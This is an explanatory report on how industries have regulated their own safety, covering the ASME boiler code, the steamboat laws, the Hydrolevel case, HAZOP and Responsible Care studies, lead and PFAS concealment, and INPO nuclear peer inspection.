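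In March 1905 a boiler explosion flattened the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117, according to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Another boiler exploded in December 1906 at a shoe factory in Lynn, also in Massachusetts. The state then adopted binding rules that, among other things, limited the pressure in cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch.

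ASME's own histories differ on who set up the five-member board that drafted the rules. In *The True Harnessing of Steam*, the society assembled it, while in *140 Years and Counting*, the state did. The second version is more plausible because the board's rules had legal force.

Other states and cities wrote their own rules, and manufacturers found it expensive to satisfy them all. C.E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, described seeing a boiler with 22 official stamps on it. A single code would let manufacturers sell the same boiler everywhere. Careful manufacturers also had reason to want one because it would stop cheaper competitors from winning orders in places with weak rules.

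Edward Meier proposed a national code in 1911. He was president of ASME and also of a boiler company, ASME records. The code committee that Brennan lists had eight members:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Consulting engineer, formerly on the Massachusetts board | John A. Stevens (chairman) |
| Boiler manufacturers | H.C. Meinholz, Richard Hammond |
| Iron and steel producer | Charles L. Huston |
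| Insurance engineer | William H. Boehm |
| Professors | Edward F. Miller, Rolla C. Carpenter |
| Mechanical engineer | C.W. Obert |

Half of the committee came from companies that made boilers, supplied the metal for them or insured them. ASME says that boiler users and government agencies also took part in the wider effort. According to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, states and cities that had adopted the code, or were about to, had their own conference committee from October 1916.

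The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, ran to 114 small pages. Its full title, in ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914), promises rules for building stationary boilers and for their "allowable working pressures". The code set minimum qualities for the steel and specified how to make joints, what safety valves and gauges to fit, and how to test the finished boiler. For the shell it used a simple formula:

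Maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (inside radius × safety factor)

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. The safety factor for a new boiler was 5. If a new boiler has a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and seams 80 per cent as strong as the plate, the formula allows a pressure of about 147 pounds per square inch. If the seams are only 60 per cent as strong, it allows 110. An inspector could calculate this pressure from a few measurements, and two inspectors in different states would get the same answer.

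The code's design rules could also prevent explosions caused by cracks that an insurer's inspector could not reliably find. In many older boilers the edges of the plates overlapped at the seam, and tiny cracks could grow there, hidden, for decades. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old steam engines, explains that neither careful operation nor tapping the metal with a hammer protects against these cracks, and that the code restricts such seams because of this slow growth.

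The code had no legal force until states and cities wrote it into their laws, usually by citing it rather than copying out the text. South Carolina's law, as published by the state's licensing department, South Carolina LLR, uses the code to set the maximum pressure of any boiler that carries ASME's symbol. An owner who wants a special design must show that it is equally safe. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code.

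Public officials enforced the code. In December 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which Myers called the "enforcement body" of the code committee. It set common qualifications for inspectors and registered boilers for a fee of 25 cents to three dollars. Brennan reports that by 1924 its stamp was on 20,000 boilers and 338 inspectors held its commission. Insurers kept a large role in inspection because many states accept the work of a qualified insurance inspector in place of an inspection by their own staff.

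### Explosions before and after the code

HSB counted almost one explosion every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 a year. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives HSB's figures for 1880 as 170 explosions, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. For 1887, *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, gives 198 explosions, with 652 people killed or badly hurt. Recorded explosions therefore rose during HSB's first two decades. But the number of boilers also rose, and HSB probably got better at hearing about accidents, so the totals cannot show whether individual boilers became safer.

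Comparable counts for the years after 1915 are scarce. The National Board recorded 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996, but it counted any failure of equipment or staff, and most were not explosions of the kind HSB listed. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding". *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, describes catastrophic failures as rare and credits codes and standards. Severe explosions clearly became much less common than in the 1880s, when HSB was recording one every two or three days, but neither source shows how much of the decline the code caused.

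Much else changed over the same period. Steel had begun to replace wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and manufacturers first used seamless steel boilers in the next two decades. In the 1930s they introduced welded drums, X-ray examination of the welds and reliable flame controls. Many factories also replaced their own steam engines with electric motors, so fewer boilers stood near large numbers of workers. State inspection spread alongside the code, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with a good series of accident figures.

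Some of the new technology also made the engineers' job harder. The Wisconsin Industrial Commission explained in its 1956 rules that boiler owners wanted higher pressures and temperatures for economy, and that builders needed alloy steels and welded joints to keep such boilers acceptably safe. The code helped because the committee could revise it, and by 2001 it had grown from 114 pages to more than 16,000.

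### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

Better figures exist for an earlier attempt to prevent boiler explosions, which the federal government made without insurers. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress responded with its first safety law, under which district judges appointed steamboat inspectors. The law did not define what made a boiler safe, and it barred anyone with a financial interest in making boats from being an inspector, which excluded many people who understood boilers. A second law, in 1852, named acceptable boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, and required pilots and engineers to have licences.

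Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Grouped into five-year periods, their annual estimates work out as follows:

| Period | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 38 | 196 |
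| 1834–38, before the first law | 53 | 23 | 273 |
| 1839–43, after it | 39 | 10 | 81 |
| 1848–52, before the second law | 69 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57, after it | 29 | 2 | 19 |

The explosion rate fell after each law, but Langlois and colleagues conclude from their statistical analysis that only the second had an effect. The rate had been falling since the 1820s, and there were few explosions in any one year. The drop after 1852 was more abrupt, from 16 explosions that year to 5 the next, although traffic grew.

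Better equipment explains part of the improvement. Steamboats often exploded at or near the dock because the main drive shaft powered the pump that fed water to the boiler. When the boat stopped, so did the pump, and the water level fell while the fire kept burning. In the years before 1852, many boats acquired a separate pump that kept working at the dock, and crews began to get glass gauges that showed the water level.

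Research also helped. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate explosions. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. The report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers saw it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in his own study and printed 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved safety more than the rules did. That may be true of the long decline, but pumps and published research spread gradually, so a law seems more likely to have caused the sudden drop in 1853.

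The boiler code set a standard before it had inspectors to enforce it. The first steamboat law had provided inspectors without a standard, and the second provided both, though local officials enforced it unevenly. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and far more passengers than it was fit to carry, exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress put steamboat inspection under a central federal service.

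### How insiders used the code against a rival

By the 1970s manufacturers could hardly sell boiler parts that did not meet the code. The people who interpreted the code therefore had power over their competitors, and two of them misused it. These facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

A boiler that runs short of water can overheat and explode, so the code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to a set level. McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for these devices for decades, used a float. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, used a fixed probe with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not shut the boiler down needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

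John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. Its chairman, T.R. Hardin, was an executive vice president of the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. The conglomerate ITT held a controlling interest in Hartford Steam Boiler and acquired McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, as usual, so Hardin answered a question he had helped to write.

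In his reply, written on ASME notepaper and signed by an ASME employee, he warned that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The reasoning was faulty, because an installer could mount the probe high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, the committee conceded that the code did not forbid time delays. But it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the affair in 1974. ASME investigated, failed to discover that James had helped write the original question, and decided that its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold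 all its assets, except the lawsuit, for scrap value.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford Steam Boiler for $75,000, which left ASME to face a jury alone. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but the Supreme Court held it liable by six votes to three. James and Hardin had appeared to speak for ASME, and customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation. The Court reasoned that if ASME could escape liability by not knowing what its volunteers did, it would have an incentive not to find out.

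Justice Powell argued in dissent that ASME was as much a victim as Hydrolevel. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and he doubted that any procedure could stop a volunteer determined to cheat. He feared that ASME might stop answering questions. The majority noted that ASME had already begun publishing its replies to technical questions and had corrected some of them after review. Publication would not stop every fraud, but it would have let Hydrolevel see the letter when ASME issued it, instead of hearing about it months later from a former customer.

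The trial court had awarded more than $7 million. An appeals court found that excessive, and the parties settled for $4.75 million after a second trial on damages. Standards bodies now had to worry about what their volunteers did in their name. The Court did not rule on honest interpretations with a reasonable basis in safety, so a committee could still reject a rival's product for good technical reasons.

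The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti Competitive Behavior the Hydrolevel Case* (2011) defends including industry experts on such committees if the committee balances competing interests and members disclose their own. Balance alone would not have helped Hydrolevel, because Hardin could answer for the subcommittee without consulting it. A McDonnell & Miller executive later recommended keeping James on because of his skill in getting committees to "legislate" in favour of the company's products, and described this as a planned strategy.

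### The conditions that made insurers' inspection work

Boilers exploded every few days, so the insurer HSB could compare those that failed with thousands that did not, and correct its prices and standards within a few years. A mutual insurer of nuclear plants sees far too few accidents to do this, and insurers of AI systems have no comparable record yet.

Most of the causes were also measurable. An inspector could gauge the thickness of a plate, check a safety valve and look for leaks, and the same defects mattered in nearly every boiler. The exception was hidden seam cracks, which required a change in design. Electrical equipment also suited testing, because a laboratory could overload a switch on purpose and watch what happened.

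Refusing cover works as a sanction only if the owner cannot easily find a more lenient insurer or do without one. Boiler insurance was optional in HSB's early years, so a factory owner who disliked inspection could go uninsured. Fire insurers had more power because few owners could borrow money against an uninsured building. State law eventually stopped boiler owners from avoiding inspection by going uninsured, because it required inspection whether or not they had a policy.

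## Safety codes run by the chemical industry

Chemical engineers in the 1960s couldn't rely on checking for the same few defects everywhere, as boiler inspectors could. Their companies were building much larger plants around new processes, and a dangerous fault might exist in only one plant in the world. Engineers at ICI, then Britain's largest chemical company, developed a way to find such faults in the drawings before the plant was built.

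### The hazard and operability study

*Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile of ICI's best-known safety engineer, credits Ken Gee, a production manager, with the first hazard and operability study (HAZOP). ICI already used a technique called critical examination to question management decisions, and Gee applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. He spent three days a week on it for four months and found many hazards and operating problems that the designers had not foreseen.

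*HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) dates that study to 1964 and the first trial of the finished method to 1968. ICI had commercial reasons for wanting the method. One of its new plants had taken about three years to reach full output, and the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up. Finding a fault on paper could save ICI money even if the fault would never have hurt anyone.

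A HAZOP team works through the drawings one pipe at a time. It usually includes designers and operators, with a leader who asks the questions. The team first agrees on what the pipe should do. Suppose a pump moves ten tonnes of liquid A an hour from a storage tank to a reactor, where A reacts with liquid B and gives off heat. The leader combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow, temperature and pressure. For each combination, the team asks how it could happen and what would follow.

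The first combination is "no flow". The tank may be empty, the pump may have failed, or somebody may have left a valve shut. B keeps arriving and builds up in the reactor with no A to react with. If an operator then restarts the pump, a large amount of B reacts at once, perhaps faster than the cooling system can remove the heat. The team might ask for an alarm on the pipe that also shuts off B when the flow of A stops.

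"Reverse flow" leads to a different accident. The reactor runs at a higher pressure than the tank, so if the pump stops, the mixture can flow back up the pipe and carry B into a tank full of A that has no cooling. The designer may have fitted a non-return valve, but these sometimes stick, so the team might want a second valve that closes automatically.

The leader goes on to "more flow", "as well as" (water has got into A) and "other than" (a tanker driver has filled the tank with the wrong liquid), and then to the next pipe. HAZOP doesn't calculate how likely these deviations are. The team also finds only the problems that someone in the room can imagine, so the result depends heavily on who is there.

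Many companies did HAZOP studies badly. Crawley writes that by the 1980s, people were leading studies after only a few days' exposure to the method. Some recited every guide word for every pipe, including combinations that made no sense. Some companies never finished the study or recorded what they had changed as a result. He sees signs that people still regard HAZOP as a "necessary evil" whose recommendations they can overlook.

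The best figures on HAZOP's results come from ICI. The company appointed Trevor Kletz as a full-time safety adviser in 1968, after accidents had killed five people in three years at one of its works. By the time he retired in 1982, according to Flavell-While, ICI's fatal accident rate had fallen from 7 to 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours worked. The rate for process hazards, such as leaks and explosions, fell from 4 to almost zero, so the rate for all other causes fell only from about 3 to 2.5. Most of the improvement was therefore in the kind of accident HAZOP is meant to prevent. But Kletz made many other changes in those years, and there is no comparison with a similar company that didn't use HAZOP.

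### From ICI to federal law

ICI "magnanimously shared" its safety methods with the rest of industry, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). Kletz's safety newsletter went to about 30 people in 1968 and to several thousand by 1982, many of them at other companies. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists the first published account of the method in 1974, an ICI guide in 1976 and a guide from the British chemical industry's trade association in 1977. ICI lost little by sharing, since it sold chemicals and not safety studies. Sharing also gave ICI a reputation for safety expertise, according to *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996*.

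Other companies had a strong reason to pay attention after 1 June 1974, when an explosion at Nypro's plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. A temporary pipe that staff had installed without a proper engineering design had given way. Kletz thought a deeper cause was the inefficiency of the process, which required the plant to keep a huge stock of flammable liquid in circulation. His 1978 article "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" argued that designers should reduce the stock of dangerous material before they add alarms and valves to contain it, an approach he called inherent safety.

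The idea was free and simple, but it spread slowly. Six years after the article, the gas that escaped at Bhopal came from a chemical Union Carbide stored in bulk for a later step of the process. The company greatly reduced such stocks only after the disaster. Kletz doubted that the people responsible had ever heard his phrase.

In 1985, in response to Bhopal, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety with money from chemical and oil companies. It publishes guidelines that any company can use, and its first book described HAZOP and other ways to look for hazards. The center had no power to make a company use HAZOP.

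The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, got that power in 1992. Its process-safety rule covers plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. Employers must analyse the hazards of each process, using a team that includes someone with experience of running it, and repeat the analysis at least every five years. They can use HAZOP, one of five other listed methods, or an equivalent. They must also resolve the team's recommendations and document what they did, which addresses the failing that Crawley describes.

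HAZOP had also reached the offshore oil industry by then. Crawley reports that a 1984 study for the Clyde platform in the North Sea led engineers to deepen the liquid seal on a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud. The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig had a standard separator that nobody had sized in this way, and its seal failed during the 2010 blowout, releasing gas into the drilling area. Crawley believes the Clyde findings could have reduced the damage, though his paper is an engineer's argument and not an accident investigation.

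### Responsible Care

Unlike HAZOP, which a company can use whether or not its rivals do, Responsible Care was meant to change the behaviour of a whole industry. Canada's chemical producers launched it in 1985, and the US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

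The US association made the code a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six sets of rules, covering matters such as pollution, process safety and relations with neighbours, with more than 100 management practices in all. The rules specified what procedures companies should have, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution rules called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

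Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote.

The association tightened its oversight gradually. According to Nash, at first only a hired consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place and began telling one of its committees which members were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. From 1994 members could ask for an outside team to check their management systems, and about half had by July 2000. The team confirmed that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, for example, but did not judge whether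 the plan worked.

Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and deliver to their customers, were much stricter with their members than the manufacturers were. Their association removed three companies in 1995 for refusing a review of their policies, and later nine more for refusing inspections. Nash attributes this strictness to pressure from the manufacturers. Under Responsible Care, manufacturers were supposed to check their distributors, so distributors faced a different audit from each supplier and preferred a single one that all would accept. A distributor that refused to be audited could lose its supply of chemicals, while a manufacturer that neglected the code risked little more than embarrassment.

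### Pollution at member plants

King and Lenox ran the first large test of the code, using the yearly reports of toxic releases that US law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Toxic releases fell by nearly half across the industry over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Members' plants also improved more slowly relative to other plants of their kind.

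Members may have differed from other firms in ways the data did not record, so King and Lenox also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. In this model, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The estimate shrank by more than half for individual plants. For firms it grew, but its margin of error nearly tripled, because most members had belonged from the start and only the few that joined or left could contribute to the comparison. The result therefore leaves open whether the code did harm.

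King and Lenox raise another possible explanation for the results. Firms that joined may have reported their releases more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. They would then also have had less real waste left to cut.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

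They reached this figure with instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. It needs a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives an example. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow can meet the code more cheaply and may decide to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then joins too, although nobody has put pressure on it, so any change there should be due to membership.

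The technique could mislead if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana. Pollution in Louisiana would rise, and the technique would wrongly attribute the increase to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on their instruments, but such checks can miss a flaw that all the instruments share.

The size of the estimate also changed between versions. The earlier version covered 2,735 plants and found no average effect on pollution per employee, though in several variants of the analysis membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent. Neither version found that members polluted less, and neither did King and Lenox. That is the most secure finding about the code, and the evidence that it made pollution worse is weaker.

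### Accidents at member plants

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Using instrumental variables, it estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. Matching each member plant with a non-member that had similar recorded characteristics gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

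Their slides for the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show how much the larger figure depends on the model. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members actually had more of these than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only when the model estimates how many accidents members would have had if they had stayed out:

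| Accidents per 100 member plants a year, as modelled | Outside the code | Inside the code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents related to process safety or the code | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The first row is credible only if members' plants were by nature almost four times as dangerous as non-members' plants. Some difference is likely, since members were larger and worked with more toxic materials, but four times is a lot. The second row is even less credible, because the model predicts more accidents related to process safety or the code than accidents of all kinds, which include them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, and the margins of error are wide because the data include only 304 accidents. The first two differences are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser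 standard than most researchers use, and the third is not significant.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that came under strict federal limits on hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share had to cut pollution anyway, so the code required less extra work and they joined more readily. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that these limits had no direct effect on accidents, because a device that burns off fumes at the end of a process does not stop a vessel from bursting. That is true of such devices, but the federal limits for many chemical plants also required companies to find and repair leaking valves and pumps, which can prevent fires. If those repairs did prevent fires, the study attributes to Responsible Care a reduction in accidents that the regulation caused.

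Matching has the opposite weakness. It can't adjust for dangers that the data don't record, so it understates the benefit if members' plants were more hazardous than they looked. Its estimate of 0.66 would still be a worthwhile improvement, equal to nearly a third of the accidents members would otherwise have had, and it doesn't require such an extreme assumption about how dangerous their plants were.

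The trade association made certification by an independent auditor compulsory in 2005, after years of criticism that members were assessing their own compliance. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared the change in accidents at member plants after that date with the change at other plants. It covered 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, had about twice as many observations and the same result.

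This is evidence against the idea that the code needed only certification to become effective. It doesn't prove that auditors are useless, because serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed, and many members had already volunteered for outside checks before 2005.

### Whether both results can be right

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between accidents and pollution by who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and raises its insurance premiums. Managers can often reduce the risk cheaply by giving safety more attention, and the code gave them reasons to do so, since chief executives had to sign the yearly report and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Workers also want a safe plant. Cutting routine emissions usually means buying new equipment, and the company may get nothing back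 if the emissions are legal.

This explains why accidents might fall while pollution stayed the same, but not why pollution would rise. King and Lenox suggest that membership protected firms from criticism, so they felt less pressure to clean up. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that members did receive fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. But those inspections concern worker safety, so if outside pressure had been all that mattered, accidents should have risen too.

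Fuller reporting may also explain part of the apparent rise in pollution. Companies estimate their own toxic releases, and a firm that improves its monitoring may discover emissions it had missed. Companies have much less freedom in how they count deaths and hospital admissions.

The two results could therefore both be true, but the methods are not reliable enough to establish both. Each depends on a different instrument and on an assumption that nobody can fully test. The code probably prevented some accidents, but nobody has shown that it reduced pollution. Both studies compared plants that were already under federal regulation, so they don't show how the code would have performed without it. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry's own inspection body, which had a regulator's backing, seemed to do better.

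The industry's reputation did recover. The share-price spillovers that Barnett and King measured shrank mainly for accidents at member firms. Members were no better protected than non-members, so firms got this benefit without having to join. Barnett and King checked whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found no sign of it. They think the most likely explanation is that members kept the public better informed before and after accidents.

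### US accident rules in 2026

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates chemical accidents that could harm people outside the plant. Its 1996 rule borrowed heavily from OSHA's, including the requirement to analyse hazards, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. In 2024 the EPA added a requirement that some companies study whether they could switch to safer chemicals or processes, which brought Kletz's idea of inherent safety into federal law. It also required plants that had suffered an accident to hire independent auditors, and gave workers and neighbours new rights to take part and to receive information.

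On 24 February 2026 the EPA published *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise the 2024 rule. It would rescind or weaken all of these additions, according to *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (Mills and Brogdon, 2026). The EPA wants to reduce the burden on companies, remove duplication and realign its rule with OSHA's, according to AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The public comment period has closed, and in August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Several of the 2024 duties are due to begin in May 2027 unless the agency changes them first, Beveridge & Diamond notes.

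Supporters of the proposal could cite the finding that certification did not reduce accidents under Responsible Care. The comparison is loose, because Responsible Care required audits of every member, while the 2024 rule targeted plants that had already had problems. No comparable study exists for the duty to consider safer processes.

### Hazards that companies kept to themselves

ICI told its competitors how to prevent explosions because an explosion helps nobody. Companies have behaved differently when the hazard was the product itself.

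Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. The US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, and a committee then concluded that there were no good grounds for a ban but that research should continue. The government left most of that research to the industry. For about forty years the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati was funded by General Motors, DuPont and the company that sold the additive.

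Kehoe published a great deal and did not invent his measurements. He argued that some lead in the body was natural and that levels below those seen in poisoned workers did no harm. To show that it was natural, he tested people in rural Mexico, who had little contact with cars but ate from lead-glazed pottery. Few independent researchers worked in the field, so hardly anyone could correct him. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had encountered lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

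The EPA began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the new catalytic converters. Americans' average blood lead level then fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The industry had supplied nearly all the safety research on its own product, and it was wrong about a harm that affected almost every American.

Companies that made PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and stain-proof fabrics, had evidence of harm and did not pass it on. By the end of the 1970s, 3M and DuPont, the main American producers, had found signs of toxicity in animals and traces of the chemicals in workers' blood. In 1981 DuPont learned that one PFAS chemical, PFOA, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. A few years later it found PFOA in tap water near its plant in West Virginia. DuPont reported neither finding to the EPA, although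 US law had required companies since 1977 to report evidence of a substantial risk immediately.

DuPont was also a member of Responsible Care. The code's fourth guiding principle commits members to report health hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public. The association relied on companies to assess themselves, so it had no way of knowing what was in DuPont's files.

The documents came out because a farmer whose cattle were dying near the plant sued DuPont in 1999. His lawyer obtained the company's records and sent many of them to the EPA. In 2005 DuPont, whose sales that year exceeded $25 billion, agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the agency's claims without admitting liability. A separate settlement with local residents paid for the first large independent study of their health, which covered about 69,000 people. By 2012 the scientists in charge had found a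 probable link between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

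## Peer inspection in nuclear power and offshore oil

American nuclear utilities inspect one another, whereas chemical companies at first assessed their own compliance with Responsible Care. In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends engineers from one company into the control rooms of another and gives each plant a grade. INPO is probably the best-known case of an industry policing itself, and some proposals for AI are modeled on it. Oil companies considered copying it after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, but ended up with a much weaker body.

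### Why every owner depended on the worst plant

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The operators there stopped the leak in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

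The accident released little radiation, but the public reaction kept the American industry from expanding for more than thirty years, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon spill. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a set of slides by a former chief executive of INPO, reports that utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and eventually cancelled 97 plants.

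*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the head of Detroit Edison telling other utility chiefs, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Utilities could make electricity from other fuels, so a frightened government could close every reactor without cutting off electricity. A nuclear utility could therefore lose its plant because of another utility's accident, while a chemical company's share price fell only slightly after a competitor's accident.

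The utilities also had unusually little reason to keep secrets from one another. Their reactors were much alike, and each utility sold power in its own region, so an owner lost nothing by teaching a distant utility how to avoid an accident. Because regulators set prices, an owner also could not earn much extra by taking risks.

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended stricter government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created INPO. Ellis gives much of the credit to William Lee of Duke Power, and says an ultimatum made membership mandatory. The founders first wanted directors from outside the industry, but decided that utilities would not accept the authority of such a board. Utility chief executives have held most of INPO's board seats ever since.

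### How an inspection works

The commission on the oil spill described INPO's methods as they stood in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit, with nobody allowed to inspect their own employer.

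The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator, looked at maintenance and engineering, and checked whether the staff found and corrected their own mistakes. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO discouraged box-ticking, so the report was not a checklist. The visiting engineers also took ideas home, and INPO posted useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name.

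INPO was expensive to run, with about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. Utilities funded it according to how many reactors they owned. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which government agencies often struggle to do.

Each plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or a 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, in front of all the guests, INPO congratulated the owners of the plants with a 1.

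One chief executive, whom Taylor and Wolak quote from an earlier study, called this "management by embarrassment" and said the slides hit you "right between the eyeballs". Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in August 2010 that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of the company's coal-fired units. At the meeting, executives could also offer to lend staff to a struggling plant.

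A poor grade also cost a plant's owners money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the plants' owners control, covers them for damage to their own plants, decontamination and lost output. By 2010 NEIL could look at INPO's grades at least once a year, and it charged lower premiums for plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO had to show NEIL that it could arrange equally good oversight. No utility had tried, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the policy of any that did.

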